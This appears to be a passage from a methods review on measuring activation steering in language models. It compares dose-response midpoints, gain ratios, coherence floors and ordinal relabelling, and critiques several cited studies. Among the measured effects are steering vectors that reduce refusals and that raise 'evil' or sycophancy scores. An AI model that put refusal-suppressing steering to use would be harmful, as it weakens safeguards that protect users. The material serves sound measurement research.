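In all five of the audited cases, the ratio T was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. It went from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10.05 to 0.835 in Qwen2.5-7B with the vector that raises refusals. The change with dose was statistically clear in four of the five cases. Whether a model "amplifies" steering therefore depends on the dose tested.

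A sideways shift of the curve is enough to make the ratio of the late trait's gain to the early trait's depend on dose. The ratio is 0.075 at α = 0.5, exactly 1 at α = 3.5 and 1.12 at α = 5, which is close to the range in Llama. Using more doses does not settle whether a model is an attenuator or an amplifier. For Llama, the same answers make the model an attenuator by the ratio of the areas under the two curves (0.966) and an amplifier by the ratio at the highest dose (1.108), and both 95 percent intervals exclude 1.

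Very different shifts can also produce nearly the same ratio. T was 1.00 for Llama at α = 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 53, with overlapping intervals, even though the agent setting moved Llama's midpoint up and Qwen's down. Pinto found nine such overlaps among 80 comparisons, all involving Llama, which shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Such overlaps should be expected at high doses, because once both curves are near the same plateau, the ratio must be near 1 wherever their midpoints are.

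The midpoints themselves were as follows:

| Model and effect of the vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 0.69 |
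| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, more refusals | 16.7 | 37.1 | excluded | |
| Starling-7B, fewer refusals | 7.3 | 6.9 | excluded | |

Llama needed a dose about a fifth higher as an agent than in chat, and four other cases needed a lower one. Gemma's shift of −886 is large because its coefficients ran up to 4,096. Relative to its chat midpoint, it moved as far as Qwen2.5-7B did with the corresponding vector. In the six usable cases, the upper plateaus agreed to within 0.013, on a scale where 1 means every answer, so the two settings differ mostly in potency. Equal plateaus don't guarantee equal effects, because a vector that suppresses refusals drives the refusal rate toward zero in both settings, whatever the starting rate.

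### A midpoint from two answers

Pinto excluded a case if either midpoint lay above the dose at which the steering vector stopped separating the two settings better than random vectors of the same length. One of the two excluded cases, the vector for more refusals in OLMo-2-7B, shows how badly a fit can go wrong. In the agent setting, the vector worked well up to α = 30, where it raised refusals among coherent answers by 99.5 percentage points. At α = 43 the increase was gone, but by then only 2 of the 200 agent answers were coherent, and none of the chat answers were.

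As a result, the fitting program inverted the agent curve, so that it fell as the dose rose, and put the midpoint at 37.1, between two tested doses. The weighting made this worse because the program gives more weight to averages with less uncertainty, and it assigned the smallest permitted uncertainty to any average whose uncertainty it could not compute. The average of two answers was one of these, so it had as much influence as any point on the curve.

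The shift was +20.4, far larger than Llama's and in the same direction. Using the dose at which the measured responses first cross the halfway level gives −3.6 instead. Pinto accepts neither figure, although keeping +20.4 would have strengthened the claim that shifts go both ways.

### A failed forecast, and the limits of the midpoint

Pinto also tried to forecast the shifts without generating any text, using the way steering changes a model's next-token probabilities. The forecast ranked the shifts perfectly for the first four models, and the ranking was still perfect when a fifth was added. This is limited evidence, since a random ranking would put four models in the right order one time in 24. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its shift would be positive and the largest of all relative to its activation norm. The fitted formula gave +56, but the measured shift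 was −886, so both parts of the prediction failed.

The claim that shifts go in both directions depends on Llama alone. When Pinto refitted the curves without the doses above the validity limit, Llama's shift grew to 1.35, but its interval, −0.03 to 1.59, now included zero. The argument against the gain ratio holds without Llama, because T still passes through 1 in all four remaining cases.

The sizes of the shifts are less certain than their directions. Replacing the logistic formula with other S-shaped curves changed the shift in midpoint by up to a factor of three, and the logistic fit best in only one of five cases. In three of the five, the shift a quarter of the way up the curve differed clearly from the shift three quarters of the way up, a difference that neither a single midpoint nor a single gain can represent.

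The midpoint also takes more doses to measure. Pinto required at least five doses on both sides of it, with the highest at least four times the lowest. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent curves in the earlier paper's data met that standard. Pinto had hoped that the midpoint would be measurable where a ceiling made the gain ratio impossible to compute, but found no such case. With a wide enough range of doses, the ratio could be computed for every curve.

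### When a slope is enough

If the curve is straight over the range of interest, none of this matters much, because its slope is the same everywhere and doesn't change when the curve shifts sideways. Slopes are also less noisy than gains. With thirteen evenly spaced doses from 0 to 6 and equal, independent errors of size σ in the average scores, the standard error is 0.15σ for the slope and 0.24σ for the gain at α = 6 divided by 6. Pinto acknowledges that Tan and colleagues, who fitted their slopes to logit differences, found largely the same trends when they repeated the analysis over other ranges of coefficients.

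A researcher can check straightness before relying on a slope. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models toward five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measured the effect with a moral questionnaire, taking each model's expected rating from 1 to 5 under its own token probabilities, so there was no judge and no random sampling. For each model and concern they used seven doses, from −0.2 to 0.2 times the average activation norm, and fitted a line through the unsteered score:

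slope = Σρᵢ·Δᵢ / Σρᵢ²

where ρᵢ is the dose and Δᵢ the change in rating. A curve passes their filter if the line has an R² of at least 0.90, a p-value of at most 0.05 and a positive slope. Of the 70 combinations of model and concern, 68 passed. Hatching in their chart of slopes marks the cells whose R² is too low.

For nearly straight curves, the slope, gain and area give about the same ranking, and changing the range within the tested doses makes little difference. The filter would also have prevented the reversal between the two invented traits. Up to α = 2.5, the early curve has an R² of 0.98 and the late curve 0.83. Up to α = 5, the values are 0.77 and 0.94. Only one curve passes the filter over each range, so there are never two slopes to compare. However, this means that each analysis excludes a steerable trait because of where in the dose range its score rises.

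A curve can pass this test without being straight. The "nervous" scores from Feng and colleagues rise unevenly but have an R² of 0.901, although with only four points their p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the requirement. A straight curve also doesn't establish that the scores have equal intervals, because a curved response and a scale that bends the opposite way can combine into a line.

The dose range was also short. Yu and colleagues report slopes of 0.13 for the base version of Mistral-7B and 2.62 for the version trained to follow instructions. At the largest dose, scores change by only about 0.03 and 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most smooth curves look straight over such a short range, so the slope is a reasonable measure of how sensitive the model is to small doses, but it doesn't show where the response would level off. They had a good reason to stop at that dose, since accuracy on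 a multiple-choice knowledge test never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points within that range in the 11 models they checked. They also chose the steered layers by their dose-response behavior, so 68 out of 70 is not the pass rate for an arbitrary layer.

Applying the same filter to judge scores could reject effects that are perfectly linear but weak. The questionnaire ratings contain no sampling noise, so even a change of 0.03 can form a clean line. Judge scores are averaged over sampled answers, and their noise can be as large as a weak effect. If researchers dropped the traits that failed, they would be left with the strong ones and could conclude that steering is more reliable than it is. Reporting the failures along with the uncertainty of their slopes avoids this.

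### The best score under a coherence floor

Another option is to give every vector its own best dose and compare the results. Kelkar and colleagues did this for sycophancy, using a separate set of questions to find the coefficient at which each vector moved the log-odds furthest, in the expected direction, from the average for random vectors. At the chosen doses, three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) reduced the log-odds of the sycophantic answer 68 percent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B. All the vectors had length one, and in each model the coefficients for the roles and the purpose-built vector were equal in size, so the comparison was at equal distance. Like any gain ratio, the 98 percent applies only to the dose at which it was measured.

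Their selection rule did not include a check that the text still made sense. For the Pacifist role in Qwen, it led them to choose a coefficient of 500, at which the model repeated a single phrase, and they had to leave that result out of the comparison.

A coherence floor builds this check into the summary. Jin and colleagues define the peak score under a floor τ as

P(τ) = the highest mean trait score at any tested dose whose mean coherence is at least τ

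Unlike the slope and the midpoint, this number does not depend on the length of the steering vector, and finding it requires only the order of the averages.

The floor makes the peak depend on potency again, relative to the dose at which the text degrades. If coherence fell below 75 just after α = 2.5 for both invented traits, the early one would peak at 95 and the late one at 50, although each can reach 100. A low peak can therefore mean that the vector hardly produces the trait at any dose, or that the text becomes incoherent before the trait appears. For example, Jin and colleagues found a peak of 3.3 for evil with ordinary steering in Qwen3-8B at a floor of 75, and the peak alone can't show which explanation is correct.

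In Qwen, the trained controller's average score across evil, sycophancy and hallucination peaks at 82.3, compared with 64.0 for ordinary steering. That lead comes entirely from evil, where the controller reaches 71.5. Ordinary steering scores higher on both sycophancy (89.9 to 87.2) and hallucination (98.7 to 88.1).

The height of the floor can change a ranking as well. Jin and colleagues report the trait and coherence scores of their controller in Llama-3.1-8B at up to four strengths per trait. For four of the seven traits, these are the highest scores under different floors:

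| Trait | No floor | Floor of 70 | Floor of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 79.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Impolite | 76.7 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Apathetic | 64.1 | 64.1 | 36.5 |
| Evil | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

"Humorous" ranks first without a coherence floor, "impolite" ranks first with a floor of 70, and "humorous" ranks first again with a floor of 75. At 75, "apathetic" loses 28 points and falls behind "evil" because the coherence of its strongest setting is 73.5, which is 1.5 points below the floor.

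The small number of settings partly explains this. In the full sweep of thirteen strengths, with twice as many questions, "apathetic" reaches 57.9 at a floor of 75 and stays ahead of "evil" at 43.0. With only a few doses, a trait's score can drop sharply if one dose narrowly misses the floor, so the peak at several floors is more informative than the peak at one.

Coherence is also an average with sampling error. Jin and colleagues also chose the controller's strength for each of the three traits on ten questions, requiring a coherence of at least 75, and then tested it on ten others. On the new questions, all three traits still met that floor in Gemma-3-4B, but only two did in Qwen and one in Llama. The trait scores were more stable, even though picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate the true peak. From the original sweep to the held-out questions, the controller's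 average trait score went from 75.1 to 75.6 for Llama, from 82.3 to 80.3 for Qwen, and from 86.0 to 84.8 for Gemma.

Finally, a peak score does not show how far steering moved a trait. With ordinary steering in Qwen, optimism peaks at 97.7 and sycophancy at 89.9. Judging by the range of scores that Jin and colleagues could request from their controller, the unsteered model scores above 60 for optimism but below 20 for sycophancy. Steering therefore raises optimism by less than 40 points and sycophancy by about 70 or more, even though optimism has the higher peak.

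## Comparing effect sizes across traits

A gain in points treats every point on the scale as equal, which matters most when two traits start from different places. In gpt-oss-20b, the optimism vector that Zeng and colleagues tested raised the average score from 76.0 to 86.3. Suppose that another trait rises from 40 to 50. The gains are almost the same in points, but not on other scales:

| Measure of the gain | 76.0 to 86.3 | 40 to 50 |
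|---|---|---|
| Points | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Share of headroom | 43% | 17% |
| Log-odds | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Points after replacing each score s with 10√s | 5.7 | 7.5 |

If the scores are only ordinal, the data give no reason to prefer one row over another. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1 to 5 on a rating scale could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41.

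Headroom and log-odds look like neutral corrections for the ceiling, but each assumes a particular spacing. If a trait goes from s₀ to s₁, its share of headroom is

(s₁ − s₀) / (100 − s₀) = 1 − (100 − s₁) / (100 − s₀)

If a rise is measured by the fraction of the remaining distance to 100 that it covers, going from 0 to 50 counts the same as going from 50 to 75 or from 75 to 87.5. Log-odds stretch the bottom of the scale as well as the top, so a rise from 1 to 5 counts about as much as a rise from 40 to 78. Ranking traits by log-odds therefore relies heavily on how the judge assigns scores as low as 1 and 5.

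### Gains that vanish or reverse

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, each tested after 5 and 20 seconds. Recall falls in both conditions, but further in the second. Whether this means people forget faster in the second condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. With two of them, forgetting is faster in the second condition, with the third it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower in the second.

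Comparing gains between traits has the same structure, with traits in place of conditions and doses in place of delays. Three of the traits that Feng and colleagues steered show how much can depend on the labels:

| Trait | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Gain in points | New labels | Gain in new labels | Final score ÷ first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 13.1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
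| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 31.9 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 28.4 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 2 | 1.6 |

The new labels keep all nine averages in their original order, but every trait gains exactly one unit per dose. Taking logarithms instead, which amounts to comparing ratios, changes "self-interested" from the trait with the smallest gain to the one with the largest. Feng and colleagues say that this trait strongly resists activation and attribute the resistance to safety training. Its score is still low at the highest dose, but whether it moved less than the others depends on how much change a point represents near the bottom of the scale.

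Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that two influences that only add together in the latent quantity can appear to interact in the score if the relationship between that quantity and the score is curved. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, used Loftus's argument to show how psychologists can avoid mistaken conclusions about forgetting and aging.

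With three traits and three doses, the order of the scores can sometimes rule out parallel curves. Loftus describes a test for this called double cancellation, in which the traits are p, q and r and the doses are a, b and c. If r at dose b scores at least as high as q at dose c, and q at dose a scores higher than p at dose b, then r at dose a must score at least as high as p at dose c. If it doesn't, no relabelling can give all three traits the same gains. The traits in the table pass (69.2 is above 62.4, 30.5 is above 12.6, and 51.1 is above 20.8). They had to pass, because the new labels make their gains equal.

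### Averages that come out backwards

Those examples treat each average as if every answer had received that score. When scores vary, comparing two averages can even get the direction of the difference wrong. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) compares methods that treat ratings as ordinary numbers with an ordered-probit model, which treats each rating as a band on an unobserved bell curve. For ratings of two films, the two analyses found strong differences in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fitted the data much better.

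A ceiling alone can cause such a reversal. Suppose the latent trait expression in one set of answers averages 110 with a standard deviation of 40, another set averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the judge records everything above 100 as 100. The average scores are then 88.6 and 98.0, so the first set scores lower even though it expresses more of the trait.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, examine surveys in which people call themselves "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. They conclude that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness, without assuming the shape of the distribution, are unlikely ever to hold. Assuming normal distributions helps only if both groups have exactly the same variance. For example, replacing each latent value x with eˣ preserves the order of the values but changes the average of a normal distribution with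 mean μ and standard deviation σ to exp(μ + σ²/2). A group with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 then averages 2.7, while a group with μ = 0.3 and σ = 1.5 averages 4.2, even though its original mean was lower. In nine areas of happiness research, Bond and Lang reversed the standard results with transformations they considered plausible.

Steering experiments rarely have equal variances. Zeng and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores in Qwen3-8B rose with the dose. When variances differ, even the direction of a change in the latent average can depend on the spacing assumed between score levels.

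### What survives every relabelling

Some comparisons hold up under any order-preserving relabelling, provided that both traits share one scale. Let the first trait go from a₀ to a₁ and the second from b₀ to b₁, and let f be any relabelling that preserves order. If the first trait starts no higher (a₀ ≤ b₀) and ends no lower (a₁ ≥ b₁), then f(a₀) ≤ f(b₀) and f(a₁) ≥ f(b₁). Subtracting gives

f(a₁) − f(a₀) ≥ f(b₁) − f(b₀)

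so the first gain is at least as large whatever the spacing. Loftus calls this pattern a crossover interaction when the two curves meet or cross. If both traits rise and neither range contains the other, there is always a relabelling that favours the first trait and another that favours the second. It only has to stretch the part of the scale that one trait covers and the other doesn't.

Eight of the ten traits in Feng and colleagues' experiment score higher at α = 2 than at α = 0. Ignoring sampling error, the rule determines which effect is larger in only ten of the 28 pairs these traits form. For example, "careless" rises from 2.8 to 96.2, a range that contains the rise of "inventive" from 63.3 to 96.1. It doesn't contain the rise of "outgoing" from 45.4 to 97.7, because that ends 1.5 points higher.

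Some of the pairs the rule leaves unsettled are less doubtful than others. When two traits are compared, the part of the scale they both cover cancels out. For "careless" and "outgoing", this leaves 2.8 to 45.4 for "careless" and 96.2 to 97.7 for "outgoing". The order of their gains would reverse only if a point in the upper stretch were worth more than 28 points in the lower one. "Inventive" gains 32.8 points and "consistent" gains 28.4. Removing their overlap leaves 16.6 points for "inventive" (79.5 to 96.1) and 12.2 for "consistent" (51.1 to 63.3), so a point in the lower stretch would have to be worth only 36 percent more than one in the upper stretch to reverse the order. In the earlier example of a judge with evenly spaced thresholds, the value of a point varied by a factor of eight, so the comparison of "careless" with "outgoing" is fairly safe and that of "inventive" with "consistent"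 is fragile.

With the individual scores, a researcher can apply a stricter version of the rule that accounts for the spread of answers. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the average relabelled score is

f(0) + Σ [f(c) − f(c − 1)] · (share of answers scoring at least c)

where c runs from 1 to 100. Steering changes only the shares, and the relabelling changes only the weights in front of them. One trait's gain is therefore at least as large under every relabelling exactly when, at every cutoff, the share of its answers at or above the cutoff rises by at least as much. Suppose that the shares scoring at least 20, 50 and 80 rise by 30, 40 and 25 percentage points for one trait, and by 20, 35 and 30 for another. The first is ahead at two of the three cutoffs, but a relabelling that stretches the region around 80 would put the second ahead.

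Economists have proposed using medians to get around Bond and Lang's argument. Oparina and Srisuma (2019), in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, note that the order of two medians stays the same under every increasing transformation. Medians can therefore show that the typical steered answer has more of a trait than the typical unsteered one. They don't help with comparing gains, because a difference between medians depends on the spacing of the scores as much as a difference between means does.

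### Separate rubrics

The discussion so far has assumed one scale for both traits, but the judge scores each trait under its own rubric, so each may need its own relabelling. Zeng and colleagues' trait description for impoliteness mentions being "curt, dismissive, or unnecessarily harsh", while the one for evil refers to harmful, deceptive or malicious outcomes. A curt reply might earn a high score for impoliteness, but an equally high score for evil would require something much worse. Even if one trait rose from 5 to 95 and the other from 40 to 60, the judge's scores would not establish which had changed more. They would establish only the direction in which each trait moved, subject to the earlier caveat about averages.

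Even scales for the same thing can disagree. In *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, Carpentras and Quayle (2022) built two scales from five survey questions about trust in science, answered by more than 140,000 people. One scale combined the first three questions and the other combined the last three. People who scored 4 on the first scale scored about 4 on the second, but people who scored 10 on the first scored about 7 on the second. The same change in trust would therefore look about twice as large on the first scale. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups of people translate happiness into survey answers in the same way, and the tests consistently rejected this hypothesis.

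One judge applying every rubric might be more uniform than a population of survey respondents, but that would be something to demonstrate.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Researchers often compare effects measured in different units by dividing each by the standard deviation of the scores. This removes the unit if the score rises in a straight line with the trait. Near a ceiling the line flattens, which shrinks the gain and the standard deviation by different amounts.

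In the next example, latent expression rises by 20 for both traits, with a standard deviation of 20 throughout. The judge records values above 100 as 100 and values below 0 as 0.

| Latent average | Average score | Gain in points | Gain ÷ unsteered standard deviation | Gain ÷ steered standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 50.0 to 69.4 | 19.4 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 100 to 120 | 92.0 to 98.3 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 1.21 |

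The true answer is 1 in both rows. Dividing by the unsteered standard deviation makes the trait near the ceiling seem to have changed about half as much as the other, while dividing by the steered one makes it seem to have changed more. If every answer gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. This does happen, as the smallest standard deviation that Zeng and colleagues report for a combination of trait, layer and dose is 0.00.

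Away from the ceiling, the standard deviation still depends on the test questions. Very similar questions tend to produce similar answers, so the same change in points gives a larger standardised gain.

### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues make the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 17 traits relevant to therapy, 19 generic ones such as sarcasm, eight for teaching young children and nine for agents that carry out tasks. They classify each trait by its unsteered score, B, and its average gain, Δ.

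- Natural: B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- Steerable: B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer.
- Intractable: B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the method produces no usable vector or signal.

These are the number of traits with each label and the average gain:

| Group | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
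|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agents | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

(The table leaves out evil in gpt-oss-20b, for which the usual method gave no vector.)

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's defaults, while the defaults "barely move". Some of this pattern comes from capping scores at 100. A trait that starts at 90 or above can gain at most 10 points, so it will be classified as natural even if its vector is perfectly effective. Gaining 10 points takes half the available headroom for a trait that starts at 80, but only an eighth for one that starts at 20.

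The study plots the gain against the unsteered score, which adds to the problem because the gain is the final score minus the unsteered one, so a high unsteered score lowers the gain by arithmetic alone. If unsteered and final scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between unsteered score and gain would be −0.71. With the spreads in Feng and colleagues' ten traits, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of −0.82, and the observed correlation is −0.75. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that defaults resist steering. Plotting final scores against unsteered scores would avoid the subtraction, but not the ceiling.

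Subtracting the vector is a better test of whether a default can move, because a trait near the ceiling has plenty of room to fall. Feng and colleagues did this for three traits that would all count as natural under the audit's rules:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

All three barely change with steering in one direction and fall by 19 to 41 points with steering in the other. Zeng and colleagues used no negative coefficients in their main experiments and list not testing them systematically as a limitation.

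The labels also don't quite follow the printed rules. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b is labeled steerable with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, although that label requires a baseline below 70. The rules have no label for a trait that starts high and gains more than 10. Zeng and colleagues also tried predicting the labels from the unsteered score alone, and reported that nine traits (four in Qwen and five in gpt-oss-20b) scored below 70 but were labeled natural. Unless the two analyses used different baseline scores, those labels also conflict with the rules. The gain seems to determine most labels, which would explain why shifting the baseline cutoff changed none of them, even though five Qwen traits lie within five points of it.

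The prediction from the unsteered score matched the final label for 92.5 percent of traits in Qwen and 88.5 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Much of that agreement is automatic, since traits with high baselines have little room to qualify as steerable. The traits not predicted to be natural are more informative because they had room to rise. From the reported counts, 28 of 33 such traits were steerable in Qwen and 17 of 27 in gpt-oss-20b. A high baseline can't explain why the other 10 in gpt-oss-20b were not steerable.

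Several other findings don't depend on comparing gains. Both models already score fairly high on the agent traits without steering. Of the 17 therapy traits, a psychologist who had not seen the results called seven desirable and ten undesirable. The six traits that were natural in both models were all among the desirable seven. If six of the 17 were picked at random, all six would be desirable about once in 1,800 tries, although the traits overlap and only one person judged them. This result comes mainly from how the models behave without steering.

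The direction of a trait's change is also easier to defend than the trait's rank. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the humor vector lowered the humor score by 27.4 points on average. Zeng and colleagues list humor among the most natural traits because their rule sets no lower limit on the gain, but a fall that large is a strong effect in the wrong direction. The ranking of the most steerable traits is much weaker evidence. In Qwen, hyperbole ranks first with 42.3 points and impoliteness second with 40.8, but the two traits were scored under different rubrics and the scores have no error bars. Hyperbole also ranks first in gpt-oss-20b, with 45.5 points, so its high rank is not limited to one model, but the same judge scored both models under the same rubrics.

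The audit also steered Qwen with two generic traits at once. Both traits collapsed in 40 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, and in none of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as natural traits acting as anchors. But Qwen has only three natural generic traits, so each of the 51 pairs includes at least one of those three. The count also depends on spacing, because a pair counts as collapsed when both scores fall more than 20 points below their peaks with one vector.

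### The case for using the numbers anyway

Many researchers treat ratings as ordinary numbers. In a sample of 94 papers on human-computer interaction from 2024 that analysed ordinal data, Syiem and Velloso found that 71 of 257 tests for differences across several groups or factors were versions of analysis of variance, which compares means. Defenders reasonably argue that such methods are robust, meaning that they usually give sound answers even when the data violate their assumptions. According to Syiem and Velloso, this defence mostly concerns totals or averages of several survey items, and there is wide agreement that it doesn't extend to single items. A judge's trait score is closer to a single item. Averaging it over 200 answers reduces noise but doesn't change the spacing between points on the scale.

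Robustness supports claims about one trait at different doses. If most answers become more sycophantic when α goes from 0 to 2, a test of means and a test based only on ranks will usually agree that sycophancy rose. Robustness also supports comparing two traits that start and finish in nearly the same places under comparable rubrics, because a change in spacing then affects both gains alike. It doesn't support ranking traits that cover different parts of the scale. Collecting 10,000 answers per trait would give very precise estimates of the gains of 10.3 and 10.0, but taking square roots of the scores would still reverse their order.

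A more radical defence is to treat the score itself as the quantity of interest. A university does this with exam marks when it admits everyone above a certain mark, whether or not equal marks represent equal knowledge. Similarly, a company that blocks any answer a given judge scores above 50 for impoliteness needs to know how steering changes that judge's scores. On this view, it is a fact that hyperbole rose by 42.3 points and impoliteness by 40.8, under stated rubrics and with a named judge. Comparing the two rises makes sense if there is a reason to count their points equally, such as a safety index that adds them up. The comparison doesn't show that the model itself is more susceptible to hyperbole, or that its training protected less against it.

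Shares of answers have a clearer unit than points. If the share of answers scoring at least 50 rises from 10 to 40 percent for one trait and from 60 to 80 percent for another, steering put 30 more answers in every hundred over the cutoff for the first trait and 20 more for the second. Someone who has to review flagged answers can compare those numbers directly. But they don't show which trait the vector shifted more, because the same shift moves fewer answers across the cutoff when most are already far from it. Loftus's original argument was about percentages of this kind.

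## Comparing effect sizes across layers

Comparing effect sizes across layers avoids one problem of comparing them across traits, because the trait, rubric and test questions are the same at every layer. Any relabelling of the scores therefore applies to all layers alike. The unsteered score is also the same for every layer, apart from sampling noise.

The layer that ends higher therefore has the larger gain, provided that a larger share of its answers reaches every cutoff score. Suppose that at α = 1, 90, 70 and 40 percent of layer A's answers score at least 20, 50 and 80, compared with 75, 45 and 15 percent of layer B's. If layer A is also ahead at every other cutoff, its gain is larger under any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order.

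The size of one layer's advantage over another still depends on the spacing of the scores. If every answer scores 20 without steering, 80 with steering at layer A and 50 with steering at layer B, the gains are 60 and 30, so layer A looks twice as effective. It would look 1.7 times as effective if each score s were replaced with 10√s, and 2.9 times as effective if each were replaced with s²/100.

Doses are harder to match across layers. At each layer, α = 1 adds a different vector, and the activations it is added to usually get longer with depth, so comparing layers at equal α does not isolate the effect of depth. Raj instead sets the dose as a fraction of the activation norm, η. At η = 0.20, Raj steered one behavior and measured the effect on another at seven depths in four models. The probability of the trait-expressing answer changed by about 0.036 on average at 42 percent of the models'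 depth, but by only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. At least for these side effects, depth therefore matters even when the relative dose is the same.

### Ties at the ceiling

The next table gives invented trait scores for four layers:

| Layer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 48 | 78 | 95 |
| 16 | 10 | 38 | 81 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
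| 20 | 10 | 22 | 58 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| 24 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 70 | 78 |

At α = 1, layer 16 scores 23 points higher than layer 20 and 57 higher than layer 12. At α = 2.5, all three score in the nineties and layer 16 scores lowest. With 200 independent answers per setting and a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.5 points, so another run could easily change the order at α = 2.5. Relabelling the scores can't fix this, because answers that all score 100 stay tied.

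Comparing the layers at α = 1 breaks the tie, but it favors the layer with the larger effect per unit of α. Linear interpolation gives a score of 50 at α = 0.64 for layer 16 and at α = 0.89 for layer 20. If one unit of α is 12 percent of the activation norm at layer 16 and 6 percent at layer 20, those doses are 7.7 and 5.3 percent of the norm, so layer 20 is more potent relative to the norm.

### How studies choose a layer

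The simplest rule is to steer every candidate layer at one high dose and choose the one with the highest trait score. Izawa and colleagues steered the outputs of the components inside each layer at α = 2.5. Trait scores rose substantially only at the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. A ceiling on the scores could hardly have affected this choice, since the other layers barely responded.

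For ordinary steering of the residual stream, they reused the layers that *Persona Vectors* had found most effective by testing every fourth layer. In Qwen2.5-7B this was layer 20, except for hallucination, which used layer 16. In Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 16. Zeng and colleagues tested every fifth layer. The best layer in Qwen3-8B was most often 20, followed by 25, and in gpt-oss-20b it was most often 15. Testing only every fourth or fifth layer can find the region where steering works best, but not the exact peak.

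Some studies steer in both directions and look for the largest difference in scores. Raj first compares α = 1 with α = −1 at every layer, then tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the layer with the largest difference. Raj then chooses the layer with the largest sum of the best upward gain and the best downward gain. This sum equals the highest score minus the lowest, so the unsteered score cancels out, but layers that reach both the ceiling and the floor still tie. The chosen layers were 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Raj compared layers at equal α, not equal η.

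*AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers vision-language models to ask for clarification or list several answers when a question is ambiguous, also compares α = 1 with α = −1. It averages the difference across models and datasets and picks layer 21 for all of them. This makes chance results in any one condition less likely to determine the layer, but a shared layer may suit some models poorly, given how much the best depth varied between Raj's models.

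Another approach tunes the coefficient α separately for each layer. The experimenter raises α while coherence stays above a floor, lowers it when coherence drops below, and compares the highest trait scores found at each layer. This removes the need for a common unit of dose, because each layer is steered up to its own limit. Strong layers can still tie near 100, and the result depends on the chosen floor.

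*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) replaces the floor with a weighted geometric mean of trait and coherence, and picks the layer and coefficient with the highest average. A floor uses only the order of the scores, but a geometric mean lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on the other, so the choice can also depend on how the scores are spaced. With equal weights, a trait score of 90 and a coherence score of 60 give 73.5, while 70 and 80 give 74.8. If each trait score s is replaced by s²/100, the results are 69.7 and 62.6, so the first setting now scores higher.

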